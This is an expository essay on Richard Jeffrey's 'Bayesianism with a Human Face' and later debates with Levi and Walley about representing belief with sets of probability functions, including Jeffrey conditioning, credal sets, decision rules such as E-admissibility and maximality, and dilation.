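# Richard Jeffrey's "Bayesianism with a Human Face" and belief states as sets of probabilities

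## What did Jeffrey argue in 1983?

Richard Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* is an essay about how to describe the beliefs of someone who is uncertain. Jeffrey (1926–2002), an American philosopher at Princeton, published it in 1983 in *Testing Scientific Theories*, a volume edited by John Earman. (Jeffrey and his critic Isaac Levi later cited the same essay as 1984.) Bayesians measure degrees of belief as probabilities, and most had described a person's whole belief state with a single probability function. Jeffrey argued that a set of such functions usually describes a real person better, and that someone who uses sets can still be a Bayesian.

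A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A probability function assigns a number on this scale to every proposition in a given set, under three rules. No number is negative, a proposition that must be true gets 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. For example, if rain gets 0.3, no rain must get 0.7. The usual argument for these rules is about betting. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and are certain to return only a dollar. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and credences are coherent when nobody can make a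 Dutch book against them.

Bayesians respond to learning E by conditioning on it, which means replacing the old credence p(H) with p(H given E) for every H. The probability of H given E is p(H and E) divided by p(E). Bayesians evaluate options by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller gives Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. A lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has expected utility 3/4. If the traveller is indifferent between this lottery and a trip to Bangkok, Bangkok also has utility 3/4.

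Jeffrey opposed a view that the philosopher of science Clark Glymour had attributed to Bayesians in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980). On Glymour's definition of Bayesianism, an ideally rational agent has one probability function over a class of sentences rich enough to express every hypothesis and every possible piece of evidence, and changes that function by conditioning on new evidence. Jeffrey said he was not a Bayesian by this definition. He used the word for people who choose what maximizes expected utility relative to some probability assignment, which leaves open whether there is only one such assignment and how it should change. He also thought Glymour's definition fitted the Bayesian tradition less well than it seemed to. Bruno de Finetti had denied that it makes sense to speak of unknown probabilities, but had never said that a person must have a credence in everything. Leonard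 Savage had derived a unique probability function from axioms about preference, but did not regard those axioms as final.

Jeffrey argued that conditioning does not cover every case of learning, because people often learn something they cannot state. Suppose that a listener is about to hear a recording of someone reading Shakespeare and is sure the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, with credence about 0.5 in each. On hearing the voice, the listener raises the credence in Gielgud to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound justify the change, but the listener cannot put them into a sentence and so has no proposition E to condition on. The listener cannot condition on "It is Gielgud" either, because that is not certain. Jeffrey's rule for such cases starts from the new credences. Write O for Olivier, G for Gielgud, p for the old credence function and q for the new one, and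 let H be the hypothesis that the reader loved Vivien Leigh. Then q(H) = q(O)p(H given O) + q(G)p(H given G), with q(G) = 0.9. If the listener's credence in H was 0.95 given Olivier and 0.05 given Gielgud (figures chosen only for illustration), q(H) is 0.14, down from 0.5. Philosophers now call this rule Jeffrey conditioning. It is correct when the evidence does not change the conditional credences. That holds here because the voice affects the listener's other credences only by changing the credences about who is reading. When q(G) is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning, which Jeffrey accepted wherever its own conditions hold.

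### The argument from fragmentary preferences

So far this is a dispute about how one function should change into another. Jeffrey's second complaint was about having one function at all. His argument runs through preference. In his decision theory an agent ranks propositions by how desirable it would be for each to be true, and the theorist looks for probabilities and utilities that would produce the ranking. The steps, slightly reconstructed, are these:

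1. What matters about a belief, for the purpose of measuring it, is its role in guiding action. Two belief states that go with exactly the same preferences are therefore one belief state.
2. A probability function fits a person if, together with some assignment of utilities, it yields the preferences that the person has.
3. Real people rank only some propositions against some others.
4. Many probability functions fit such a partial ranking equally well.
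5. The person's belief state is therefore the set of all the functions that fit.

Jeffrey took the first step from Frank Ramsey, who had described measuring belief as measuring it "qua basis of action". Jeffrey called this step intelligible and clearly Bayesian, but added that he did not insist on it. The third step brings in real people, and it depends on what preferences are. Some economists equate preference with what a person would choose. In that case a person's preferences have no gaps, since anyone who faces two options ends up with one of them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and a person may well have no judgement on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists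 ask only that a person could complete an incomplete ranking without breaking the other rules of rational preference.

Jeffrey worked through a small example. Let W be the necessary proposition, which is true whatever happens ("A or not-A", for instance). An agent is indifferent between A and B, prefers both to W, prefers W to both not-A and not-B, and is indifferent between those two. In a second ranking, the agent puts C above D, D above W, W above not-C, and not-C above not-D. Only W appears in both rankings. The agent therefore prefers A to not-C, for example, but has no view on how A compares with C, or on how "A and B" compares with anything.

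Set the desirability of W at 0, which merely fixes the zero point of the scale. The desirability v of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it can come true, weighted by their probabilities. W comes true either along with A or along with not-A, so

0 = p(A)v(A) + p(not-A)v(not-A).

Rearranging gives the odds on A:

p(A)/p(not-A) = −v(not-A)/v(A).

The same equation holds for B. Since A and B are equally desirable, and so are not-A and not-B, the odds are the same and p(A) = p(B). For C and D, the equation gives odds of −v(not-C)/v(C) and −v(not-D)/v(D). The first fraction has a larger denominator because C is better than D, and a smaller numerator because not-C is less bad than not-D. The odds on C must therefore be lower than the odds on D, so p(C) is less than p(D).

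That is all the agent's preferences settle. Suppose that the desirabilities of C, D, not-C and not-D are 3, 2, −1 and −2. Then p(C) is 1/4 and p(D) is 1/2. Change the last two desirabilities to −6 and −8, which leaves the ranking exactly as it was, and p(C) is 2/3 and p(D) is 0.8. The ranking gives no ground for choosing between these pairs, so Jeffrey identified the belief state with every function p for which p(A) = p(B) and p(C) < p(D). (In the theory that Jeffrey had developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, even a complete ranking normally leaves more than one function standing, but the argument from fragments does not need that result.)

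Gaps can also occur when a person has some exact credences. Suppose that someone puts A at 0.3 and B at 0.8 and has never thought about the two together. The probability of "A and B" cannot exceed 0.3, the smaller of the two. It also cannot fall below 0.1, because not-B has probability 0.2, so at most 0.2 of A's 0.3 can lie outside B. Any value from 0.1 to 0.3 is coherent. Choosing 0.24, the product, would amount to judging A and B independent, and the person has made no such judgement. Jeffrey thought a Bayesian need not commit the person to an exact figure. But if the person discovers that A and B are logically incompatible, the probability of "A and B" drops to 0, which is below the range, and at least one of the original credences must change.

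### What a set of functions represents

Jeffrey compared a single probability function to a maximal consistent set of sentences in ordinary logic, which is a consistent set that contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. Nobody's beliefs are that complete. Logicians use such sets because of Lindenbaum's Lemma, which says that an assignment of truth and falsity to some sentences is consistent exactly when it can be consistently extended to all of them. De Finetti had proved the counterpart for probability, that an assignment of numbers to some sentences is coherent exactly when it can be extended to a probability function over the whole language. On this view, a complete function represents one possible completion of someone's opinions, and its use is to test whether the opinions the person does have are coherent.

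Jeffrey used the word "probasition", by analogy with "proposition", for a set of probability functions that represents a belief state. One can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and of each world as a probability function that gives every sentence either 0 or 1. A probasition is also a set of probability functions, but they can give sentences values between 0 and 1 as well. Levi's term, "credal set", became the standard one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee, in which each function is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents the person.

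An agent updates a credal set on E by conditioning every member on E, leaving out any that give E probability 0. For example, the members' values for H might run from 0.2 to 0.5, with E four times as probable on each member if H is true as if H is false. Learning E then multiplies each member's odds on H by four. The lowest value rises from 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) to 0.5 (even odds), and the highest rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Jeffrey expected conditioning to shrink a credal set in some cases, though it can also widen one.

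Jeffrey immediately conceded that a set of probability functions has an artificially sharp boundary, a weakness the British statistician I. J. Good had pointed out. Each function is either in the set or out of it, but a person may find some members more acceptable than others, and some excluded functions only slightly worse than those included. The natural repair is to weight the functions with a probability distribution over them. Good rejected this because he thought averaging the functions by their weights would produce a single function with an exact credence for everything, which the set was meant to avoid. He proposed a set of weightings instead, then if necessary a set of weightings over those, and so on, in the hope that vagueness would matter less at each higher level.

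Jeffrey thought that Good had been misled by an analogy with coin tossing. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and each function in the set treats the tosses as independent with a fixed chance x of heads, where x can be anything from 0 to 1. If all these functions are weighted equally, their average gives heads on one toss probability 1/2 and heads on two tosses probability 1/3, so the probability of heads on one toss given heads on another is 2/3. One toss is therefore evidence about the next under the average, but not under any function in the set. This was not a problem for de Finetti, because he treated the functions as other people's hypotheses about an objective chance, and averaging over hypotheses is how one arrives at a credence. But Good's functions were candidates for a satisfactory set of credences. If only the functions in the set are satisfactory, their average is not, because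 it is outside the set. Jeffrey interpreted the weights as a person's preferences about which function to act on, with equal weights representing indifference.

The coin example shows that someone can attach weights without having to average them. But it favors Jeffrey's case because that particular set excludes its own averages. Many credal sets include theirs, and for those he can rely only on his reading of the weights. He did not pursue the point. He allowed that Good's higher levels might be needed to represent real opinions adequately, and said that plain sets were enough for the uses he had in mind.

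Subjective Bayesians, whether or not they use sets, also face the objection that if coherence is the only rule, any coherent opinion is allowed, however strange. Jeffrey answered that people rarely hold such opinions, just as hardly anyone wears chain mail on a city bus, though it is legal. People mostly judge as they find they must, and suspend judgement when they can. For example, someone who will learn tomorrow how many of a batch of propositions are true, and doesn't need a credence in any of them today, is unlikely to spend the evening working one out. This seems right as a description of people, but it gives no reason to criticize the rare person who does hold bizarre but coherent opinions, and Jeffrey did not claim that it did.

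### The sets in use

In scientific inquiry, Jeffrey let "p" range over all the probability functions that the inquirers regard as reasonable. He counted evidence as supporting a hypothesis when it raises that hypothesis's probability under every one of these functions.

A long section of the essay applies this idea of support to the problem of old evidence, which Glymour had raised. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier, and other physicists found the argument very strong. But if scientists already give the evidence E probability 1, then p(H given E) equals p(H), and conditioning on E adds no support for the theory H. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, a paper in the same volume, traced the trouble to the assumption that a coherent agent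 is certain of every logical truth. Such an agent sees everything a new theory implies as soon as someone proposes it. Real scientists have to find out that the theory implies the old fact, and on Garber's account this discovery is what supports the theory. Garber therefore treated "H implies E" as an unanalysed sentence to which an agent can give a middling credence, provided that the agent gives probability 0 to H being true and implying E while E is false. In his numerical example the agent gives H 0.4, "H implies E" 0.4, both together 0.3, and E itself 1. On learning that H implies E, the agent raises the credence in H to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Jeffrey objected that this account made no use of the fact that E was known to be true, and with help from David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore he gave that fact a role. Newton, Jeffrey conjectured, hoped that his theory would imply the truth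 about the tides before he knew in detail what that truth was. Finding that it does will support the theory for someone in Newton's position if he was not already sure that it implied nothing false about the tides, and if learning that it implied something or other about them would not have made him doubt it more. Glymour had already agreed that the discovery of a connection is what counts, but he doubted that the connection was simple implication or that degrees of belief explained much about it. In the continuing dispute, Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of this type can solve the problem, and Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, finds fault with recent versions that replace strict implication with looser kinds of explanation.

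Jeffrey's simplest demonstration that one can reason with a whole set of probabilities at once concerns prediction. Suppose someone knows that s of n past trials succeeded, but not which ones, and regards the past trials and the next one as alike in every relevant respect. That person gives each of the n + 1 trials the same probability of success, x. The expected number of truths among some propositions is always the sum of their probabilities (de Finetti's "law of small numbers", which Jeffrey called as trivial as Bayes's theorem and as useful), so the expected number of past successes is nx. Since the person knows there were s successes, nx = s, and the probability of success on the next trial is s/n. With 7 successes in 10 trials, it is 0.7.

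The credal set here contains every probability function that makes success equally probable on each of the n + 1 trials and fits the known total of s successes in the first n. Its members disagree about a great deal, including whether the trials are independent, but they all give success on the next trial probability s/n. The person gets an exact and useful answer without choosing among them or conditioning a prior. The answer depends on the judgement that the trials are equally probable, which is easy to lose. Someone who saw which trials succeeded gives each past trial probability 1 or 0, so the trials are no longer equally probable and the derivation no longer applies. That person may still settle on s/n for the next trial if the successes came in no apparent order, but s/n would be a poor forecast if the first s trials all succeeded and the rest failed.

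Jeffrey ended by warning against the temptation to read such a set as a "blurry representation of a sharp state of belief", as if one function in it were the person's real opinion and the others were there only because nobody had measured that opinion finely enough. He wanted people to reason with the variable p "without imagining that there is an unknown true answer" to the question of which function it is. The prediction example shows that people can reason well without such an answer. But gaps in a person's preferences do not by themselves show that there is no answer, since the person might still have an exact credence that none of their preferences reveal. The first step of the argument, that belief states with the same preferences are the same state, rules this out, but Jeffrey had declined to insist on that step. Levi, whose theory of credal sets dated from 1974, soon objected that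 Jeffrey had conflated two different ideas.

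## Did Jeffrey, Levi and Walley mean the same thing by a set of probabilities?

Jeffrey, Levi and Walley did not mean the same thing by a set of probabilities, though Jeffrey at first thought that he and Levi agreed. In the 1983 essay, Jeffrey wrote that Levi's *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) adopted "what looks to me like the same characterization" of belief states and merely labelled it un-Bayesian. He based this on a theorem about complete preference rankings, which is separate from his argument about fragmentary ones.

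The theorem belongs to the decision theory that Jeffrey had developed with Bolker. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, gives its central condition: if A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" comes between them in the ranking. Now suppose that an agent's ranking has no gaps at all, and that probabilities p and desirabilities v fit it, with v(W) = 0. Then so does every pair p′ and v′ for which

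p′(X) = p(X)[1 + kv(X)]

v′(X) = v(X)(1 + k)/(1 + kv(X)),

provided that 1 + k and all the factors 1 + kv(X) are positive. The new desirability v′ rises whenever v rises, so the ranking stays the same. The product p′(X)v′(X) is always 1 + k times p(X)v(X), so the new desirabilities still average correctly. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* prints a minus sign in the first formula, which would destroy this proportion.)

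For example, suppose that exactly one of three things will happen: a gain G, a loss L, or neither, N. Their probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and their desirabilities are 1, −1 and 0. With k = 0.2, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the desirabilities become 1, −1.5 and 0. The loss is now less probable but worse, and these changes cancel out in every comparison the agent makes. If nothing in the ranking is better than G or worse than L, k can be anything between −1 and 1, and the probability of G can be anything between 0 and 1/2. The probability of N stays at 1/2 because the agent is indifferent between N and W.

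Jeffrey identified the belief state with the set of all probability functions that occur in such pairs. This uncertainty is odd because its extent depends on how much the agent cares about a proposition, not on the evidence. The probability of G would have the same range even if the agent knew that two tosses of a fair coin would determine whether G was true.

### Imprecise and indeterminate credences

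In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) replied that Jeffrey had confused two ways of using a set of probability functions. In the first, the agent has, or is at least committed to having, one sharp credence in each proposition, but nobody has measured it exactly. Each function in the set is then a hypothesis about the agent's real credences, and at most one is correct. Levi called such credences imprecise. In the second, the agent regards every function in the set as permissible for calculating expected utilities, and there is no further fact about which one is really the agent's. Levi called these credences indeterminate.

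Orthodox Bayesians can accept that credences are measured imprecisely without giving up their view, because no measurement is perfectly exact, even in physics. They can also accept that people forget things, miscalculate and act under stress. Levi accepted all this too, and pointed out that someone with indeterminate credences might also not know what those credences are. He disagreed with the orthodox about ideal agents, holding that even a superhuman reasoner should sometimes refuse to adopt a sharp credence, out of "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence does not warrant one.

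Levi showed why this matters with an urn example that the economist Daniel Ellsberg had made famous. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent chooses between $100 if a ball drawn at random is red (bet I) and $100 if it is black (bet II). In a separate problem, the agent chooses between $100 if the ball is red or yellow (bet III) and $100 if it is black or yellow (bet IV). People commonly prefer I to II and IV to III, but no single probability function fits both preferences. Preferring I to II requires red to be more probable than black, while preferring IV to III requires the reverse, since yellow pays the same under III and IV.

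Levi's agent knows the chance of red but nothing about the other two colors, so the credal set gives red 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. With utility counted in dollars, bet I has an expected utility of 33.3 under every function in the set, while bet II ranges from 0 to 66.7. Bet IV has an expected utility of 66.7 under every function, while bet III ranges from 33.3 to 100. Levi calls an option E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one function in the set, and he requires agents to choose E-admissible options. Bets I and IV are both E-admissible. The functions that rank I above II are not the ones that rank IV above III, but an agent with indeterminate credences need not use the same function in two separate problems. An agent with an unknown sharp credence must use the same function in both, and so should choose III over IV after choosing I over II.

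Bets II and III are also E-admissible, so the rule allows the common choices without explaining why they are common. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* argues that indeterminate belief can make the Ellsberg choices permissible, but that a definite preference for them needs a further explanation. Levi supplemented the rule with an optional second test, which picks the E-admissible option with the best worst case. If the worst case is measured by lowest expected utility, the test picks I in the first problem (33.3 against 0) and IV in the second (66.7 against 33.3).

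### Can the probabilities be separated from the utilities?

If Jeffrey's set were a credal set in Levi's sense, every probability function in it would be permissible, and by the same reasoning so would every desirability function in the pairs. The agent could then combine any of the probabilities with any of the desirabilities, and Levi showed that some of these combinations produce the wrong ranking.

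His example has three incompatible possibilities, H1, H2 and H3, one of which must be true. Probabilities Q = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) go with desirabilities v = (1, 0.5, 0), and probabilities Q′ = (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) go with desirabilities v′ = (1, 0.3, 0). The desirability of "H1 or H3" under the first pair, for instance, is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4. The other compounds work the same way:

| Proposition | Q with v | Q′ with v′ | Q with v′ |
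|---|---|---|---|
| H1 or H2 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| H2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| W | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| H1 or H3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| H2 or H3 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The two original pairs rank the propositions in the same order, but combining Q with v′ moves "H1 or H3" above W and H2 below it, even though the agent was supposed to have just one ranking. Mixing pairs that the formulas above connect also changes the ranking. If we combine the original probabilities of G, L and N with the new desirabilities, "G or L" has a desirability of −0.25, which puts it below N, although the agent is indifferent between them.

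Levi saw two other ways to read Jeffrey. Each function in the set might be a guess about an unknown sharp credence, in which case the set does not represent indeterminate belief. Or there might be no belief state apart from a combined state of belief and desire, which any of the pairs of probability and desirability functions describes equally well. Levi compared this reading to a view in the philosophy of physics, on which different geometries can make the same predictions if one adjusts the physical laws. Someone who holds that view would not say that the geometry of space is the set of all those geometries, because only geometry and laws together describe anything. Levi thought the same goes for probabilities and desirabilities.

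The counterexample depends on the assumption that any permissible probabilities may go with any permissible utilities. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, called this the cross product rule and admitted that it faces a serious difficulty. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish had shown that if two probability-utility pairs differ in both parts, a set of pairs that captures exactly the preferences common to both cannot obey the rule. Levi believed he could answer them. Even if he could not, giving up the rule would not rescue Jeffrey's claim, because the agent's state would then be a set of pairs, and the probabilities alone would still not represent the agent's beliefs.

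### What Jeffrey gave up

Levi went further and conjectured that Jeffrey's fragmentary rankings were also imprecise in Levi's sense, meaning that they gave only partial information about a complete ranking that any rational agent is committed to having. This is hard to reconcile with Jeffrey's closing warning against treating a set as an imprecise description of a precise state. Levi reported in a footnote that Jeffrey had denied the conjecture in correspondence, but added that Jeffrey still displayed "all the symptoms".

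Levi listed three of these. Jeffrey did not require his sets to be convex (a set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members), he allowed their boundaries to be vague, and he was willing to put weights on the probability functions inside them. None of the three is convincing. There are independent reasons to reject convexity, as we'll see. Vague boundaries are to be expected in Jeffrey's account because he was describing the opinions people actually have, whereas Levi was describing the opinions they are committed to. Jeffrey had explicitly interpreted the weights as preferences about which function to act on, not as probabilities that a function is the true one. Levi was more convincing about I. J. Good. He could not find in Good's papers the worry about averaging that Jeffrey attributed to Good, and traced it to Savage instead.

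But Levi had also described a milder position, on which a person denies that there is a fact about which function is correct and still makes decisions as if there were one. The warning at the end of Jeffrey's essay doesn't exclude that position, and his next paper, *Indefinite Probability Judgment* (1987), comes close to it. There he set out to answer Levi's questions about what Jeffrey's view was, "without addressing the merits". In passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he withdrew his 1983 claim, conceding that the spread of probabilities in Bolker's theorem arises "within a context of total determinacy about preference and indifference" and so has nothing to do with Levi's questions about decisions.

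Jeffrey still thought that a rational person may lack definite credences and preferences. He wrote that if some of the probability-utility pairs that describe an agent favor one option and some favor another, decision theory does not determine which to choose. But he was also willing to adopt a uniform distribution over the possibilities as a precise description of his uncertainty, where the philosopher Mark Kaplan would have called that precision unjustified. Levi made sets of probabilities central to decision theory, while Jeffrey said that in decision theory "I use them peripherally and ad hoc". So Levi misread the essay's account of belief, but he was largely right to suspect that Jeffrey remained an orthodox Bayesian about choice.

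Of Jeffrey's two routes to sets of probabilities, only the one through fragmentary preferences survives, and it needs a restriction. Levi allowed that Jeffrey could accommodate indeterminate credences if he let a rational agent regard several rankings as permissible. Incomplete preferences allow this, since some pairs of probabilities and utilities that fit the agent's ranking put A above C and others put C above A. But the probabilities in one pair may not fit the utilities in another. In Jeffrey's example, credences of 1/4 in C and 1/2 in D fitted desirabilities of 3, 2, −1 and −2 for C, D, not-C and not-D. If these credences are combined with the other desirabilities that fitted the ranking, 3, 2, −6 and −8, W has a desirability of −3.75 when calculated from C and −3 when calculated from D. Incomplete preferences therefore yield a set of probabilities alone, rather than a set of pairs,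 only when something else fixes the utilities, as when an agent compares bets for money and values every dollar equally.

Hájek and Smithson make an argument similar to the first route in *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities*. They suppose that a person's mental state is the set of probability and utility functions that make the best sense of the person's behavioral dispositions. They argue that if the set contains several probability functions, the person's credences are indeterminate. Levi's objection also applies to this argument when the probability functions are paired with different utility functions.

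### Walley's buying and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley began from bets in a currency of constant value, so this problem does not arise for him. His *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) extended work by C. A. B. Smith and Peter Williams. De Finetti had identified a person's credence in rain with a single price, at which they would either buy or sell a ticket worth $1 if it rains. Walley allowed two prices. The lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price the agent will pay for it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price the agent will accept for it. Someone might buy the rain ticket for at most $0.30 and sell it for at least $0.60. Between the two prices, the agent has no obligation to trade either way, as Wheeler explains in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*.

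Selling the rain ticket for $0.60 has the same result as buying a ticket on no rain for $0.40. In each case the agent gains $0.60 if it doesn't rain and loses $0.40 if it does. The agent's buying prices therefore determine its selling prices.

Walley first requires the prices to avoid sure loss, which means that nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Coherence, in Walley's sense, requires more. Suppose an agent will pay $0.30 for a ticket that pays if the next ball from an urn is red and $0.20 for one that pays if it is black, but at most $0.40 for a ticket that pays on either color. Nobody can exploit these prices. But the agent is willing to pay $0.50 for the first two tickets, which together are equivalent to the third, so $0.40 cannot really be the agent's highest price for the third.

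The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* gives three conditions that together amount to coherence:

1. The buying price of a gamble is at least the gamble's lowest possible payoff.
2. The buying price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate buying prices.
3. Multiplying all of a gamble's payoffs by a positive number multiplies its buying price by the same number.

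For de Finetti's single prices, the second condition is an equality. It cannot be an equality here, because the agent's prices for rain and no rain add up to $0.70, while the two tickets together are worth exactly $1.

By a theorem, buying prices are coherent exactly when some credal set (a set of probability functions) has those prices as its lowest expected values. In the rain example, one such set contains every function that gives rain a probability from 0.3 to 0.6. A set with only the two functions that give rain probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 would produce the same prices, because an average of two expected values is never lower than the lower one. Different sets can therefore correspond to the same prices, but each coherent lower prevision matches exactly one credal set that is both convex and closed (a closed set includes its own limits).

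The match holds only if the agent has prices for gambles in general, not just for tickets on single events. Wheeler imagines tossing a soup can, which may land on its top, side or bottom. He constructs two credal sets that both give the top a probability from 0.15 to 0.50, the side from 0.25 to 0.60 and the bottom from 0.15 to 0.50. The two sets give every event the same range of probabilities. But for a gamble that pays 1 euro if the can lands on its side and costs 1 euro if it lands on its bottom, the lowest selling price is 0.45 euros under one set and 0.35 under the other.

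### Choosing from the same set

Walley's sets are indeterminate in Levi's sense, despite the word "imprecise" in his title, since no member is the agent's true credence. The two still disagreed about choice. Suppose that p(H) can be anything from 0 to 1 and that an agent has to pick one of three options: 1 unit of utility if H is true, 1 unit if H is false, or 0.4 for certain. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one function in the set. The sure 0.4 fails this test because, under every function, at least one of the bets has an expected utility of 0.5 or more. Walley used a weaker rule, maximality, which permits an option unless some other option has higher expected utility under every function in the set. The bet on H does better than 0.4 only when p(H) is above 0.4, and the bet against H only when p(H) is below 0.6. Since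 neither bet does better under every function, the sure 0.4 is maximal.

Levi objected that maximality ignores how much is at stake. In his example, one bet wins $55 if H is true and loses $45 if it is false, a second does the reverse, and the third option is to refuse both. At any value of p(H), at least one of the bets has an expected gain of $5 or more, so refusing is never best. If each bet instead wins $45 or loses $55, both lose $5 on average when p(H) is 0.5, and refusing is best. Levi thought a good rule should treat these cases differently. E-admissibility does, but maximality permits all three options in both.

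Walley had noted that the two rules agree if the agent can also choose at random among the options. A fair coin toss between the two unit bets has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever p(H) is, so it beats 0.4 under every probability function. Levi answered that such mixtures are rarely available, and that if they always were, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options. His second point is correct, but anyone who is free to take either bet can usually toss a coin first, and an agent who will abide by the toss has a good reason to turn down the 0.4 under both rules.

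E-admissibility also has a drawback. The sure 0.4 is E-admissible when either bet is the only alternative, but not when both bets are available. Levi accepted this because, on his view, choosing an option does not mean ranking it above the others. Adam Elga later objected to decision rules for credal sets more generally.

### Is indeterminacy required, and must the set be convex?

For Levi, rationality sometimes requires indeterminate credences. Part of his argument (Levi 2002, *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*) concerns changes of mind. A person who comes to doubt a sharp prior and considers replacing it with another must treat both as permissible for a time, in order to compare them without begging the question. This is a good reason to allow indeterminate credences, but it shows only that people need them while they are reconsidering. Levi agreed that sharp credences are sometimes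 legitimate. His stronger claim, that they can be unwarranted even when nobody is reconsidering anything, relies on the idea behind the urn example, that a credence needs grounds such as known chances. Jeffrey held only that indefinite credences are permitted. Walley's coherence conditions are neutral on whether credences should be sharp, since an agent whose buying and selling prices are always equal satisfies them and has de Finetti's sharp credences.

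Levi also required credal sets to be convex. He argued that when someone is torn between two functions, every weighted average of them is a possible resolution, and that someone suspending judgement shouldn't rule any out in advance. Jeffrey's counterexample in 1987 was a person whose only opinion is that A and B are independent. Every function in that person's set treats A and B as independent, but an average of such functions can make A evidence for B, as it did with the coin tosses in Jeffrey's essay, and the person denies that A is evidence for B. This case seems to me too strong to dismiss as confusion about the person's own opinions, and Levi's argument doesn't show that conflicts must be settled by averaging.

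Walley did not need Levi's argument, because a set and its convex version give the same buying and selling prices and the same maximal options. If one option has higher expected utility than another under two functions, it also does under any average of them. But the E-admissible options can differ. Suppose a set contains just two functions, one giving H probability 1 and the other giving it probability 0, and the options are a unit bet on H, a unit bet on not-H, and a sure 0.6. Under each function, one of the bets has the highest expected utility, so the sure 0.6 is not E-admissible. Adding the averages of the two functions makes it E-admissible, because it is the best option when p(H) is 0.5.

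## Can an agent with a set of probabilities learn and choose well?

In 1983 Jeffrey said little about how evidence changes a credal set, only that in some cases one would expect conditioning to shrink it, perhaps in the sense of reducing its diameter. The diameter is the largest difference between the probabilities that any two members give the same proposition. If one member gives rain a probability of 0.2, another gives it 0.7, and no two members differ more on any proposition, the diameter is 0.5.

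He was right to hedge, because learning can also increase the diameter. Suppose all the members give E probability 0.1 and agree on the probability of everything that might happen if E is false, but their values for p(H given E) range from 0 to 1. Their probabilities for "H and E" then range from 0 to 0.1, so the diameter is 0.1. Learning E removes the cases on which the members agreed, and the diameter rises to 1.

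Learning that E is false would have reduced this agent's diameter to 0. But Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, measure spread as Jeffrey did and construct a case in which the diameter increases whether the agent learns a certain proposition or its negation. Their set has two members and a diameter of 0.1, which rises to about 0.17 if the agent learns the proposition and to about 0.11 if the agent learns its negation.

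### Dilation

Most of the debate about learning concerns the range of credences in a single proposition. Let X be the proposition that a fair coin lands heads, so that every member of the set gives X probability 0.5. Let Y be a proposition to which the members give probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, and suppose every member treats X and Y as independent. The agent now learns "X if and only if Y".

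A member that assigns Y probability y assigns 0.5y to "X and Y" and 0.5(1 − y) to "neither X nor Y", which add up to 0.5. Its new probability for X is therefore 0.5y/0.5, or y. The agent's credence in X has spread from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. If the agent had instead learned that just one of X and Y is true, the new probability would have been 1 − y, which has the same range. Philosophers call this dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman investigated it in a 1993 paper. The set's diameter is 0.8 before and after, so this example does not contradict Jeffrey's remark. As Stewart and Nielsen show with a nearly identical example, the members already differed by that much on something else.

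In 2010 Roger White used a puzzle to argue that dilation is absurd. An agent knows nothing about Y and gives it the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether Y is true paints over a fair coin to hide which side is heads, then writes whichever of "Y" and "not Y" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The coin lands with "Y" uppermost, so it landed heads if and only if Y is true. The agent must now give heads the whole range from 0 to 1 as well. White objected that the inscription seems irrelevant to whether a fair coin landed heads. He also argued that the agent knew before the toss that its credence in heads would spread whichever inscription came up. The principle of Reflection says that present credences should match the credences one expects to have later, so the agent should have had the spread credence from the start.

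But the inscription is irrelevant only if Y has probability 0.5. A sharp agent with credence 0.9 in Y should raise its credence in heads to 0.9 on seeing "Y", and one with credence 0.1 should lower it to 0.1. An agent with no definite view about Y can't tell which way the evidence points, so the evidence about this toss is now ambiguous even though the coin is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the second objection by pointing out that each member of the set satisfies Reflection. A member that gives heads 0.9 after one inscription gives it 0.1 after the other, and these average to 0.5. The two possible belief states after the toss have the same range of probabilities for heads, but they are different sets.

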